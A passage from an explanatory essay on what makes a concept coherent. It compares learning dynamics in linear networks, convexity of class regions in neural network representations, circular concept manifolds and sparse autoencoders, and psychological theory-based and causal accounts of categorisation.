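| Brick | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Postbox | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each attribute belongs to two items, so all four are equally common. If every item has its own input, the table can stand in for Σ<sup>yx</sup>, apart from a constant that only changes the unit of time. It has two modes, one for the birds with their three attributes and one for the red things with their colour. The singular value of a block of ones is the square root of the number of items times the number of attributes, which is √6 for the birds and √2 for the red things. With τ = 1 and ε = 0.001, the formulas give these results:

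| | Birds | Red things |
|---|---|---|
| Singular value | 2.45 | 1.41 |
| Two layers: share learned at time 2 | 88% | 17% |
| Two layers: learning time | 3.19 | 5.13 |
| One layer: share learned at time 2 | 86% | 86% |
| One layer: learning time | 7.80 | 7.25 |

The two-layer network has nearly finished learning the birds when it has barely begun to learn the red things, whereas the single-layer network learns both at the same pace. Having more than one layer can therefore bias a network toward clusters of attributes, even if the network is otherwise linear.

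### Coherence as a singular value

Saxe and colleagues also work out when a network can find a category that is hidden in noise. Suppose that *K<sub>o</sub>* items out of *N<sub>o</sub>* form a category, and that *K<sub>f</sub>* attributes out of *N<sub>f</sub>* are typical of it. These attributes occur in members with probability *p*, while everything else in the data occurs with a lower probability *q*. They define the coherence of the category as

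$$C = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \cdot \frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}}$$

The network learns a category only if *C* is above 1, and it learns the category more accurately the higher *C* is. With 1,000 items, 1,600 attributes, *p* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.1, the first fraction is 1. A category with 40 items and 40 typical attributes then has a coherence of 1.26, so the network can learn it, but one with 30 items and 30 typical attributes has a coherence of 0.71, which is too low for the network to learn it.

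This formula applies to categories that don't overlap. For data with strong category structure in general, Saxe and colleagues define the coherence of a category as the singular value of its mode, and they show that the two definitions agree where both apply. It follows directly that a network learns more coherent categories sooner, because the learning time (τ/*s*) ln(*s*/ε) falls as *s* rises, as long as *s* is more than about 2.7 times ε, which small starting weights guarantee. Since the definition equates coherence with the quantity that controls the speed of learning, how interesting the theorem is depends on how plausible the definition is.

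One argument for the definition is that it avoids the circularity that was a problem for theories of similarity, because the decomposition finds a category's members and its important attributes together. Nobody has to specify that the sparrow belongs with the duck, and the decomposition separates the birds and the red things into two modes instead of joining them in one arbitrary union. To use the principal-component measure, someone has to supply the category first.

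But a singular value also grows with the number of items. Six red things that share only their colour have a singular value of √6, the same as the two birds with their three attributes. A network would learn the two categories equally fast, though only the birds have attributes that predict one another. Speed of learning is therefore evidence of coherence only when the categories are about equally common, as they were in Rogers and McClelland's simulation.

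The definition also fits poorly with evidence for the basic level, the middle level of a hierarchy. In an ordinary hierarchy, the broadest distinction always has the largest singular value, so "animal" counts as more coherent than "bird". Saxe and colleagues can give the middle level an advantage only by assuming that categories at that level have negative similarity to each other. They point out that young children seem to learn broad distinctions first, and that the evidence for the basic level comes mostly from naming tasks with older participants.

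### What the linear case leaves out

The solution holds only if learning is gradual, the starting weights are small and roughly balanced between the two layers, and the network has learned nothing relevant beforehand. Saxe and colleagues note that learning can go very differently in a network that has already learned a lot, which would include a pretrained model trained further on a new task. They also assume that the inputs for different items are almost uncorrelated. Photographs don't meet this condition, because pictures of two different birds already have a lot in common.

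A linear network can't perform context-dependent computations either, and Saxe and colleagues say it captures very little of human knowledge of meaning. It is useful because it explains a pattern that also appears in more complex networks. The nonlinear network that Rogers and McClelland studied separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and individual items last, and the linear solution reproduces this order.

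The learning-time formula describes only the order of learning. In the small table above, the network eventually learns the red things as completely as the birds.

### Labels that follow no cluster

Larger networks can learn groupings that follow no pattern. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave training photographs random labels and trained standard image classifiers on them. The networks learned to reproduce the random labels perfectly, and training took only a few times longer than with the true labels. They could do no better than chance on new photographs, because there was no pattern to generalise.

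A label that covers two unrelated categories lies between a natural category and a random one. *Lexical Consensus* (Vera, 2026) tested such labels on photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. DINOv2, a pretrained image model whose weights were kept fixed, turned each photograph into an activation vector. Simple classifiers then learned three made-up words, such as "slithy" and "mimsy", from five examples each. Some words stood for a single category, and others for two categories whose average vectors were close together, a moderate distance apart or far apart. One classifier compared each new photograph with the average of a word's examples, another compared it with the individual examples, and a third used logistic regression, which draws a linear boundary.

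| What each word stood for | Average | Individual examples | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category | 94% | 93% | 95% |
| Two near categories | 85% | 83% | 84% |
| Two at middling distance | 65% | 65% | 64% |
| Two far categories | 53% | 53% | 54% |

The 53% accuracy on words for far categories is well above the 33% expected from guessing, though Vera describes it as approaching chance. Accuracy did fall to about chance in separate control tests, averaging 34% over 100 repetitions with scrambled labels and 30% with random vectors in place of DINOv2's. The drop from near to far categories is still large, and averaging doesn't explain it, since the classifier that kept the individual examples did no better.

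The two categories behind a word might be hard to combine because they look different or because they are different kinds of thing. To separate these explanations, Vera took 100 pairs of categories from a larger set of photographs and measured the distance within each pair both between DINOv2's average vectors and in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a taxonomy. Accuracy was about 88% for pairs that were close in DINOv2's space and 82% for pairs that were further apart, whether or not they were close in WordNet. Distance in WordNet explained almost none of the variation left after accounting for distance in DINOv2's space.

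This shows that the classifiers did not depend on the taxonomy. It is less informative about why distance in DINOv2's space matters, because the classifiers worked in that same space, so distance there was almost certain to affect them. Vera's result also applies only to frozen vectors and a handful of examples. A network that can change all its weights may move two distant clusters closer together, or memorise both, as Zhang's networks memorised random labels. The experiment does suggest that the number of examples needed to learn a category is a better sign of its coherence than a network's final accuracy.

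### Accidental correlations

The main objection to the covariation account is that it does not distinguish accidental correlations from any others. If two cows, with hooves, horns and a tail, replace the two birds in the small table, the singular value is still √6 and the learning time is still 3.19. If both cows also happen to be standing on grass, and nothing else in the table is, the cluster gains a fourth attribute, its singular value rises to √8, and the learning time falls to 2.81. By this measure, the accident has made the category more coherent and easier to learn, and the network learns "on grass" exactly as fast as "hooves".

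Rogers and McClelland suggest that causally linked attributes tend to covary with many others, while an accidental correlation is more likely to involve an isolated pair. Their network learned isolated pairs more slowly, so it would learn many real clusters before the accidental pairs. This works for a coincidence between two attributes, but the setting of a photograph is rarely a single attribute. Grass comes with fences, hedges and daylight, and in a set of farm photographs this cluster covaries with the cow's attributes. To separate the two clusters, a network needs information that these correlations don't contain, such as knowledge of what makes the attributes occur together, or photographs of cows in other settings.

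## Convex regions as a mark of natural concepts

The requirement of convexity, which was supposed to keep cat parts and car fronts from forming one concept, comes from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors. He describes concepts as regions of a conceptual space, a geometric space whose dimensions are attributes such as hue, size or sweetness and in which similar things lie close together. A single strawberry is a point in this space. His criterion is that natural concepts occupy convex regions. A region *S* is convex if, for all points *x* and *y* in *S* and every number *t* from 0 to 1,

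$$t\,x + (1-t)\,y \in S$$

As *t* goes from 0 to 1, this point moves in a straight line from *y* to *x*, so the condition means that every point between two members is also a member. *Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025) compares a convex region to the area inside a rubber band stretched around a group of similar ideas. A disc is convex, but a ring or a pair of separate discs is not.

Saying that natural concepts are convex would be trivial if "natural" meant "convex". In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) quote an independent definition by Corina Strößner, which says that natural concepts often have words in many languages and that learners acquire them without much instruction. "Bird" meets this definition, unlike Murphy and Medin's example of striped things with more than one leg.

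### From prototypes to convex regions

Convexity follows from a simple theory of how people classify. Suppose that each category has a prototype, the point that represents its most typical member, and that people assign a new thing to the category with the nearest prototype. A point *x* then goes to category *i* rather than category *j* if it is closer to the prototype *p<sub>i</sub>* than to *p<sub>j</sub>*. Writing out the squared distances and cancelling the term they share gives

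$$2\,x \cdot (p_j - p_i) < \lVert p_j \rVert^2 - \lVert p_i \rVert^2$$

The left side is a weighted sum of the coordinates of *x*, so the points that satisfy the condition lie on one side of a flat boundary halfway between the two prototypes. Such a region is called a half-space, and it is convex because a straight line between two points on the same side never crosses the boundary. Category *i* is the overlap of the half-spaces that separate it from its rivals, and an overlap of convex regions is convex. *Concept Formation* (1994), a report from Lund University, describes experiments on categorisation rules, including one of this kind.

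The derivation assumes that people measure distance the same way for every category. Suppose instead that category B is twice as varied as category A, and people allow for this by halving distances to B's prototype. If A's prototype is at 0 on a line and B's is at 3, the points −4 and 2 both go to B, while 0, which lies between them, goes to A. So people who take variability into account can form categories that aren't convex.

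The overlap of two convex regions is convex, so if "red" and "round" are both convex, "red and round" is too. Joining concepts with "or" may not preserve convexity, because the union can have a gap in it, like the one between the cats and the cars. The convexity criterion should therefore exclude gerrymandered unions.

Convexity does not exclude gerrymandered conjunctions. Murphy and Medin's rule sets a minimum for stripes, a minimum for legs and a range for weight. In a space with those three dimensions, the category is a box, which is convex. Gärdenfors could reply that people's conceptual space doesn't have those dimensions, but then the choice of dimensions, not convexity, would exclude the category.

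This is a smaller version of the problem with similarity. Tětková and colleagues prove that stretching, rotating or shifting a space never changes whether a region in it is convex. Reweighting attributes can change which things are most similar, but not which regions are convex. Convexity still depends on which attributes form the dimensions.

### Measuring convexity inside a network

Training determines what the dimensions of a network's activation space respond to. Tětková and colleagues developed two scores for how convex a class is in that space. Both scores use the model's predicted labels, not the true ones. A pretrained model may have no classes, so they freeze its weights, train a linear output layer on top and use that layer's predictions.

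The Euclidean score measures convexity along straight lines. The researchers take two inputs that the model assigns to the same class and find their activation vectors at a chosen layer. They then compute ten evenly spaced points on the line between the two vectors, feed each one into the remaining layers and count how many the model still assigns to the class. If it assigns eight of the ten to the class, the pair scores 0.8. The score for the class is the average over many pairs.

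A straight line can pass through parts of the space where no real input falls, so the graph score uses paths through the data points. The researchers link every data point to its ten nearest neighbours, then find the shortest path along these links between two members of a class. The pair's score is the share of intermediate points on the path that belong to the class. If the path between two photographs of lizards passes through four other lizard photographs and one photograph of a plant, the pair scores 0.8. A pair scores 1 if the two points are directly linked and 0 if no path connects them.

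Tětková and colleagues applied both scores to five models trained on unlabelled data. They also computed the graph score with random labels as a baseline. With *C* classes of equal size, a point on the path then has about a 1/*C* chance of belonging to the right class.

| Data | Pretrained model | Classes | Graph score with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs from ImageNet | data2vec | 1,000 | 0.13% |
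| Movements recorded at the wrist | ResNet | 4 | 25.05% |
| Recordings of spoken digits | wav2vec 2.0 | 10 | 9.15% |
| Newsgroup posts by topic | RoBERTa | 20 | 5.13% |
| Images of blood cells | I-JEPA | 8 | 12.74% |

All the real scores were well above these baselines. Fine-tuning, which trains the whole network further on the labelled classes, generally raised the scores. For blood cells, the graph score in the final layer rose from 78.4% to 98.9%.

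However, random labels are an easy baseline to beat. Suppose a class consists of two tight, unrelated clusters of equal size. About half of all pairs of points come from the same cluster, and the paths between those points stay inside the cluster. Even if every other pair scores 0, the class scores about 50%, compared with 0.1% for random labels when there are 1,000 classes. A score far above the baseline shows that a class is not scattered at random, but the class may still be an arbitrary union of unrelated clusters.

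### Convexity and later learning

If convexity helps a learner to generalise, classes that are already convex in a pretrained model should be easier for that model to learn. Tětková and colleagues compared each class's convexity before fine-tuning with its recall afterwards (the share of its members that the fine-tuned model labels correctly). In the 2023 preprint, the correlation was 0.22 for the graph score and 0.24 for the Euclidean score. Squaring these correlations shows that a linear fit on convexity would explain only 5% to 6% of the variation in recall.

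The supplement to the journal version of *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (*Nature Communications*, 2025) gives a slightly higher figure, a correlation of 0.265 between graph convexity and later accuracy across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which corresponds to 7% of the variation. In a separate analysis of only the last layer, the strength of the relationship varied widely between kinds of data. Convexity explained 1% of the variation in recall for spoken digits, 7% for photographs, 12% for newsgroup topics, 18% for blood cells and 69% for wrist movements, though there were only four classes of wrist movement. It explained 27% for all five kinds of data together, but that figure is hard to interpret because the convexity score depends on the number of classes.

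Jensen quotes Lars Kai Hansen, who led the research, as suggesting that convexity might be a useful indicator of a model's potential for particular tasks. For individual classes, a correlation of 0.265 is too weak for confident predictions. The relationship also might not be causal. If all the pictures in a class look alike, they are likely to lie close together before fine-tuning and to be easy to recognise afterwards.

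### Convexity and human similarity judgements

Convexity might still be a sign that a network groups things as people do. In *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2024) tested this on two sizes each of the vision models ViT, BEiT and data2vec, before and after fine-tuning. At every layer, they measured the graph convexity of 27 broad categories of objects. They also measured how often the object least similar to the other two in a trio, as represented in that layer, was the one people chose as the odd one out. People agree with each other on 67% of these trios, and guessing would give 33%.

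In the first half of the layers, convexity and agreement with people rose together and were strongly correlated. Agreement peaked near the middle layers and then fell, while convexity in the fine-tuned models kept rising, so the correlation in their late layers was strongly negative. In the last layer, fine-tuning raised convexity by 27 percentage points on average but agreement by only 0.6 points. For the smaller data2vec model, convexity rose from 40% to 66% while agreement fell from 41% to 34%.

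A classifier can separate its classes into convex regions without preserving the relationships between them. For example, lizards and plants can each occupy a convex region even if the lizards are closer to the plants than to other animals. Convexity describes the shape of each region, whereas the odd-one-out task depends mostly on how the regions are arranged.

Dorszewski and colleagues also tried the reverse, adjusting each pretrained model's last layer to match human choices. Agreement with those choices rose by 13.7 points on average and graph convexity by 3.1. The adjustment combined stretching, rotating and shifting, which cannot affect convexity along straight lines unless they flatten a dimension. The small gain in graph convexity must therefore come from changes in which points are nearest neighbours and in the lengths of the paths between points.

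### Categories that are convex by construction

Some learned categories are convex whether or not they are coherent. A classifier's output layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The classifier picks the class with the highest score. Along a straight line between two activation vectors, every score changes at a constant rate. If the score for "cow" is 4 higher than the score for "horse" at one end and 2 higher at the other, it is 3 higher in the middle. A class with the highest score at both ends therefore has the highest score all along the line, so its region is convex.

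Tětková and colleagues give this proof themselves and point out that the Euclidean score in the final layer is always 100%. The proof holds whatever the classes are, so Zhang's networks, which memorised random labels, also had convex classes in their final layer if they used a standard output layer.

Classes need not be convex in earlier layers, because the layers above can combine regions of almost any shape. A high Euclidean score there is therefore informative about the network. But fine-tuning trains the earlier layers to produce useful input for the final layer, so it might make any set of classes more convex. The random-label baseline doesn't test this, because the random labels were used only to compute the score, not to train the network. A better test would fine-tune a model on arbitrary unions of classes, such as "cat or lorry", and compare the rise in convexity with the rise for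 ordinary classes.

Individual neurons raise the same difficulty. A ReLU neuron fires when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, so the activation vectors from the layer below that make it fire form a half-space, which is convex. The category of neuron 4e:55, which responds to cats and cars, is therefore convex in its input space, even though the criterion was supposed to exclude categories like this.

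Suppose a network places cats near the point (1, 0, 0), cars near (0, 1, 0) and birds near (0, 0, 1). The first two coordinates add up to about 1 for cats and cars and about 0 for birds, so a neuron that fires when their sum exceeds ½ responds to cats and cars but not birds. The union of the cat and car clusters isn't convex because there is a gap between them, but the neuron's category includes that gap. Photographs may never fall in the gap, so the problem may go unnoticed.

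The same applies to any linear probe, since its category is also a half-space, and with enough dimensions a probe can fit arbitrary labels. So straight-line convexity is very weak evidence that a category found with a linear method is natural. The graph score is more useful here because it ignores empty space. It falls if a path from a cat to a car has to pass through pictures of other things.

### Linear separability in human learning

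Two categories are linearly separable if you can tell them apart without error by comparing a weighted sum of attributes with a threshold. A flat boundary can always divide two convex regions that don't overlap, so if people learn only convex categories, they should struggle with categories that are not linearly separable. Medin and Schwanenflugel (1981), in *Linear separability in classification learning*, ran four experiments and found no evidence that linear separability is a major constraint on human classification.

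*Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths, 2024) includes one of their pairs of categories. Each object has four binary attributes, coded as 1 or 0.

| Category A | Category B |
|---|---|
| 0011 | 1111 |
| 1100 | 1010 |
| 0000 | 0101 |

No weighted sum can separate these categories. The items 0011 and 1100 together have each attribute once, as do 1010 and 0101. The two pairs therefore have the same total under any weights, so the members of A cannot both be above a threshold that the members of B are both below. Geometrically, the two pairs share a midpoint, which cannot belong to both categories. People nevertheless found these categories slightly easier than a linearly separable pair.

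Networks can acquire the same preference. Marinescu and colleagues trained a small network to learn new categories from a few examples, using 10,000 categories defined by logical formulas, most of them short. The separable pair was harder for this network to learn, too. How easily a network learns a category therefore depends partly on what it has learned before.

*Linear separability and human category learning* replicated the 1981 experiments, which it says had small samples and an unusual method, and also found no advantage for separable categories. *Straight talk about linear separability* (1997) gives some evidence on the other side. It objects that most studies had used a handful of objects in categories that were hard to tell apart, and it found that separability seemed to matter more when categories had more members and clearer differences. Everyday categories such as "bird" are more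 like these larger, clearer categories, since they have many members and are usually easy to distinguish from their neighbours.

A defender of convexity can also question whether the four attributes are the right dimensions. Suppose people notice whether an object's first two attributes match, and treat this as a fifth dimension. If an object gets 3 points for a match and loses 1 point for every 1 in its code, the members of A score 1, 1 and 3, and the members of B score −1, −2 and −2. The categories are now linearly separable, and each fits in a convex region. This saves the criterion but weakens it, because almost any category can be made convex by adding dimensions after seeing it. The criterion is testable only if the space is fixed beforehand, for example from people's similarity judgements.

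### Concepts shaped like circles

Some concepts have a natural structure that isn't convex. Engels and colleagues (2024) found that certain language models represent the days of the week in a circle. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) saw the same in Llama 3.1-8B in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They filled template sentences with different values of a concept, such as the seven days, recorded the activations at one layer and plotted them with principal component analysis. Colours lay on a curved, bowl-like surface, with hue running around it. Bhalla and colleagues call such shapes manifolds, meaning curved structures with few dimensions inside a space with many.

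A ring fails the straight-line test. The point halfway between Monday and Thursday lies inside the ring, where there are no days, and the average of all seven is close to the centre. A convex region around the whole ring would include that centre.

Graph convexity handles this case better. The shortest path from Monday to Thursday runs through Tuesday and Wednesday, so it stays within the category "day of the week". The category "Monday or Thursday" is not convex because it leaves out the two days in between. For a concept like this, the sensible reading of Gärdenfors's criterion is that a category should contain whatever lies between its members along the manifold.

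Bhalla and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these shapes. They moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, and the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. Neighbouring days are close together, so the straight path between them hardly leaves the ring. This example therefore doesn't show what the model would do with a point at the ring's centre.

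Curved concepts are hard for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to capture because each SAE latent has a straight direction. In principle, a few latents could span the plane or small subspace that contains a concept's manifold, with the same latents active for every value of the concept. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama's activations and found that none did this. The SAEs spread each manifold over many partly redundant latents, each covering a limited range of values. When the concept was the calendar year, some latents carried information about the decade and others fired for years with a particular last digit.

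A latent that fires for 1984 and 1994 but not 1989 is not convex on a timeline. On its own, it might seem to pick out arbitrary years, but combined with latents for the decade, it helps specify the year. Some latents that look gerrymandered may therefore be parts of a coherent whole.

Bhalla and colleagues searched for such groups without knowing the concept in advance, by looking for pairs of latents that fired together more or less often than the activity of the other latents would explain. This recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They regard the method as an unreliable workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts make the groups less distinct.

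### Topological coherence

Another approach drops convexity and instead requires that the inputs that activate a unit lie close together. Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coherent Representations*, took this idea from neuroscience. Each of an animal's head direction cells fires for one continuous range of directions, so the active cells show which way the animal is facing.

Their definition starts from a table *M* of non-negative activations, with a row *r<sub>i</sub>* for each input and a column for each unit. For unit *j*, every input gets a weight *v<sub>i</sub>* that depends on how strongly it activates the unit. In the experiments, this was the squared activation divided by the sum of the unit's squared activations. The weights determine a centre and a spread:

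$$\psi_j = \sum_i v_i\, r_i, \qquad \mathrm{Var}_j = \sum_i v_i\, \lVert r_i - \psi_j \rVert^2$$

A representation is local if this spread is at most ε for every unit, and if the units active for any one input respond to similar sets of inputs. It is covering if each input lies near the centres of the units active for it, with a matching condition for each unit. A representation that is both local and covering is coherent. Gaukstad and colleagues prove that if the mappings between the inputs and the units of a coherent representation do not stretch distances, the inputs and the units have the same large-scale shape, differing only in details smaller than √ε. For example, if the inputs form a circle, the units have to divide it into continuous arcs.

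This differs from the sparsity that SAEs impose, which limits how many inputs activate a unit but not which ones. A latent could fire rarely and still respond to a few cats and a few cars. Spread also ranks arbitrary unions correctly in a case where the principal-component measure did not. The two clusters in that calculation each have a variance of 1 in each of ten dimensions, and their centres are at distance 5 from their common average. If all members have equal weight, each cluster has a spread of 10, and their union has a spread of 35.

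Gaukstad and colleagues turned the definition into a training objective. They tested it in autoencoders, on synthetic data and rotated handwritten digits, and on BERT's token embeddings. In BERT, it produced units for recognisable categories such as years, kinship terms, place names and units of measurement. Requiring only that activations be non-negative produced almost no such units. Because the objective reshapes the representation during training, these results show that a network can learn coherent units, but they don't show whether ordinary networks already have them.

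A limit on spread also favours narrow categories. Animals differ from one another more than robins do, so a unit for "animal" will usually have a larger spread than a unit for "robin", even if both respond to exactly the right things. Category validity had the same bias toward small groups, whereas a convex region can be any size.

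## Explanatory and causal links between attributes

Covariation and convexity do not explain why attributes occur together. A measure of covariation can give the grass under a cow as much weight as its hooves, and a convex region can contain unrelated things. In a 1985 article, Murphy and Medin proposed that the explanation comes from people's knowledge, and that a concept is coherent to the extent that it fits a person's background knowledge or informal theories about the world. For example, gills, fins and a streamlined body make sense together to anyone who has some idea of how fish swim. Psychologists call this view the theory theory of concepts.

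### Internal and external structure

Murphy and Medin distinguished between a concept's internal structure, the links among its own attributes, and its external structure, the links to other concepts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts* uses sports cars to illustrate explanatory links among attributes. A sports car's big engine helps explain why it is fast and noisy, and its speed and looks explain why it is expensive. The concept might also have external links to racing, wealth and speeding fines.

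The category "apple or prime number" has neither internal nor external structure. Nothing about an apple explains anything about a prime number, and the combination plays no part in anything else people know. Murphy and Medin pointed out that it gains some coherence as "topics of conversation with Wilma", if Wilma talks about both. This gives the category an external link without making apples and prime numbers any more alike. It still has no internal structure, which may be why it seems only slightly more sensible.

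Another example comes from the dietary laws in Leviticus, which class ostriches, crocodiles, mice and eels as unclean, and gazelles, grasshoppers and most fish as clean. Neither list looks like a category. The anthropologist Mary Douglas explained them by a belief that the creatures of the land, the water and the air each have a proper form and way of moving. An ostrich has wings but doesn't fly, and an eel lives in water but seems to lack the fins and scales of a proper fish. Someone who knows this principle could make a good guess about whether a penguin is clean. The principle belongs to a system of belief rather than to biology, so a zoologist who didn't know it might think both lists were arbitrary.

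Some everyday categories also depend on how their members relate to other things. Kurtz and Gentner (2001), in *Kinds of Kinds*, give the example of barriers. Prison bars and a raging river have almost nothing in common, except that each blocks one thing from reaching another. Kurtz and Gentner call this extrinsic coherence, and three studies supported their distinction between it and the intrinsic coherence of ordinary kinds. A neuron that responded to barriers would probably look polysemantic to a researcher who compared only the pictures that activated it.

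Background knowledge is too easy to satisfy as a criterion. With some imagination, people can find an explanation that links almost any two things, and someone who has to name a neuron from a mixed set of pictures might find one for those pictures. Requiring explanatory links doesn't rule out every shortcut either. Cows stand on grass because they eat it, so the grass in a photograph is causally connected to the cow. But a cow on a beach is still a cow, so a theory of cows also has to specify which links matter for being one.

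### Evidence from learning and sorting

Background knowledge makes categories easier to learn. In experiments reviewed by Murphy (2002), people used lists of attributes to learn to distinguish two categories. One list described a vehicle that is made in Norway, is heavily insulated, is white, drives on glaciers and has treads. The attributes on the other list had no obvious connection. People learned the connected category much more easily and remembered more about it. When they could sort the items freely, they tended to group members of the connected category together even if the members shared only one attribute, which a simple count of shared attributes would not predict.

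The psychologist Frank Keil tested which attributes children think matter for category membership. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he described an animal that looks and acts like a horse but turns out to have a cow's insides, parents and babies. Five-year-olds called it a horse, seven-year-olds were more likely to call it a cow, and adults were nearly certain it was a cow. In another story, someone dyes a raccoon to look like a skunk and operates on it so that it smells like one. Five-year-olds thought it had become a skunk, but nine-year-olds were nearly sure such a change was impossible. The older children seem to have treated colour and smell as signs of what an animal is that become unreliable when someone tampers with them.

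People often give causes more weight than their effects when judging similarity and category membership. For example, they judge a person with a cough caused by a certain virus to be more similar to someone with the same virus and a runny nose than to someone with a cough from a different virus. Woo-kyoung Ahn and Nancy Kim described this as the causal status effect in 2000. Rehder and Kim (2009) found that an observable attribute was better evidence of category membership the more it depended on a hidden cause that defined the category.

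People may weight an attribute by how many causal links it has, whether it is the cause or the effect. *The Essence of Categories* compared invented categories in which one attribute caused most of the others with categories in which most of the others caused one attribute. In both, the central attribute became essential to membership. Ease of learning is part of what "coherent" means, but the categories with a common cause were no easier to learn. Murphy's vehicles drew on what people already knew about cold places, whereas these categories came with new causal laws, so familiar knowledge may help learners more than causal structure does.

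### The coherence effect

If causal links hold a category together, whether an item fits those links should affect how people categorize it. *Causal status and coherence in causal-based categorization* (2010) defines the coherence effect as the extra evidence of membership that a combination of attributes provides when it is consistent with the category's causal laws. Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors illustrate the effect with a tropical frog. Suppose you learn that poison causes bright skin in these frogs. A frog that is neither poisonous nor bright lacks both typical attributes, but people tend to judge such an item a better member than one with only one of the two, because the absence of both is consistent with the causal law.

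The psychologist Bob Rehder explains this with causal-model theory, which assumes that people rate an item by how likely the category's causal laws are to produce it. Let *c* be the probability that a frog is poisonous, *m* the probability that poison succeeds in producing bright skin, and *b* the probability that something else produces it. A poisonous frog is dull only if both causes fail, so

$$P(\text{bright} \mid \text{poisonous}) = 1 - (1-m)(1-b)$$

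A frog without poison is bright with probability *b*. With the made-up values *c* = 0.75, *m* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.2, 84% of poisonous frogs are bright. The table compares the frequencies of the four kinds of frog with those you would expect if each attribute were just as common but the two were independent.

| Frog | Poison causes bright skin | Independent attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Poisonous and bright | 63% | 51% |
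| Poisonous and dull | 12% | 24% |
| Harmless and bright | 5% | 17% |
| Harmless and dull | 20% | 8% |

The frog that has neither attribute comes second with the causal law but last without it, which is where it would come if people simply counted typical attributes.

The same calculation produces a causal status effect, because a frog that lacks the cause (5%) is less likely than one that lacks the effect (12%). If *m* rises to 0.92, poisonous dull frogs drop to 4.8% and the difference disappears. This agrees with the main finding of *Causal status and coherence in causal-based categorization* that stronger causal relations weakened the causal status effect.

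*Causal reasoning with mental models* describes another experiment by Rehder, with more than two attributes. In some categories, one attribute caused three others, as a disease causes symptoms, while in others, three attributes could each cause a fourth. People's ratings of category membership depended on single attributes and on combinations of two or more attributes, and the ratings differed between the two causal structures.

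The size of the coherence effect may depend on how researchers present the material. Rehder has used invented categories such as Lake Victoria shrimp, in which most members have a high body weight and some have a "normal" one. Marsh and Ahn objected in 2006 that repeating the word "normal" may have made members with no typical attributes seem like better examples of the category. The effect also did not appear in an experiment where people watched videos of one event causing another instead of reading about it. The evidence is therefore stronger for causal laws that people learn from descriptions than for ones they observe.

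### Whether covariation explains the results

Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors argue that these results don't require a special role for causes. In one study they discuss, people rated a bird that lives near the ocean and eats fish as more typical than one that is white and eats fish, although both pairs of attributes covary to a similar degree. The researchers attributed the difference to the causal link between living near the ocean and eating fish. Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors reply that the first pair also goes with diving and swimming, so it belongs to a larger cluster of attributes, while white birds that eat fish share fewer other attributes.

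They explain the coherence effect with their principal-component measure. If poison and bright skin covary, both contribute to the first principal component. A frog with both attributes has a large score on this component, a frog with neither has a large score of the opposite sign, and a frog with only one scores near zero. They treat the absolute value of the score as an indicator of how well a frog fits the pattern.

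This gives the wrong order for the frogs in the table. When each attribute is coded as 1 or 0 and scores are measured from the average frog, the frog with both attributes scores 0.4, the frogs with only one score −0.3, and the frog with neither scores −1.0. The frog with neither attribute would therefore be the best example of the category, ahead of the poisonous, bright frogs that make up most of it.

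A coherence effect between two attributes still can't establish that people are thinking about causes, because simpler statistical knowledge produces the same ranking. Someone who had seen thousands of these frogs and remembered how often each combination of colour and poison occurred would rank them exactly as causal-model theory does, without knowing why poison goes with colour. Reversing the direction of causation can also produce the same percentages for the four combinations.

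However, people in the typical experiment work out which combinations of attributes to expect by reading a sentence about a causal law, not by seeing thousands of examples. Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors answer that statements such as "birds can fly because they have wings" are shortcuts to statistical knowledge that would otherwise require many examples. They add that most people's causal knowledge is shallow, since few can explain how wing size affects flight. But they accept that causal knowledge is crucial to how experts perceive coherence.

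The two accounts differ more clearly when someone changes an attribute directly. If you find a bright frog of this kind, the probability that it is poisonous is 0.63/0.68, or 93%. If someone paints a randomly chosen frog, its bright colour is no evidence of poison, and the probability stays at 75%. A person who knew only how often the attributes go together would have no basis for treating the painted frog differently from a naturally bright one. Keil's older children made this kind of distinction about the raccoon, so at least some of what people know about familiar animals goes beyond correlations among visible attributes.

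### Circularity, vagueness and what the theory is for

Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors raise a separate objection, that defining concepts by theories risks circularity because theories consist of propositions and propositions consist of concepts. How serious this is depends on the version of the theory theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the view that concepts are small theories from the view that they are parts of theories. If a concept is a theory made of beliefs, and beliefs are made of concepts, then concepts and beliefs would have to be parts of each other. Hardly anyone disputes the weaker view that concepts only take part in theories. That view is enough for a claim about coherence, because someone can already have the concepts "poison" and "skin" and then learn how they are connected in a frog.

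Another option is to replace theories with causal models, which are diagrams of attributes joined by arrows. A causal model of a bird has arrows from wings, feathers and body to flying. Its parts are attributes and causal links, so it doesn't need to contain beliefs.

It is also unclear what counts as a theory, which Keil called the most important problem for future research. In 1997, Alison Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff proposed that theories must be abstract, coherent and causal, must make predictions beyond the original evidence, and must change in response to counterevidence. Few people's ideas about sports cars would meet these demanding conditions, and neither would the fact that Wilma talks about apples. But if any relevant belief counts as a theory, the claim that coherent concepts fit people's theories excludes very little. Gopnik and Meltzoff's conditions also require theories to be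 coherent, which leaves part of the original question unanswered.

Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors add that different theories can fit the same data, and that nobody has explained why people have the intuitive biology they do. This is like Murphy and Medin's complaint that similarity is undefined until something selects the attributes. In their account, theories select the attributes, but something still has to select the theory.

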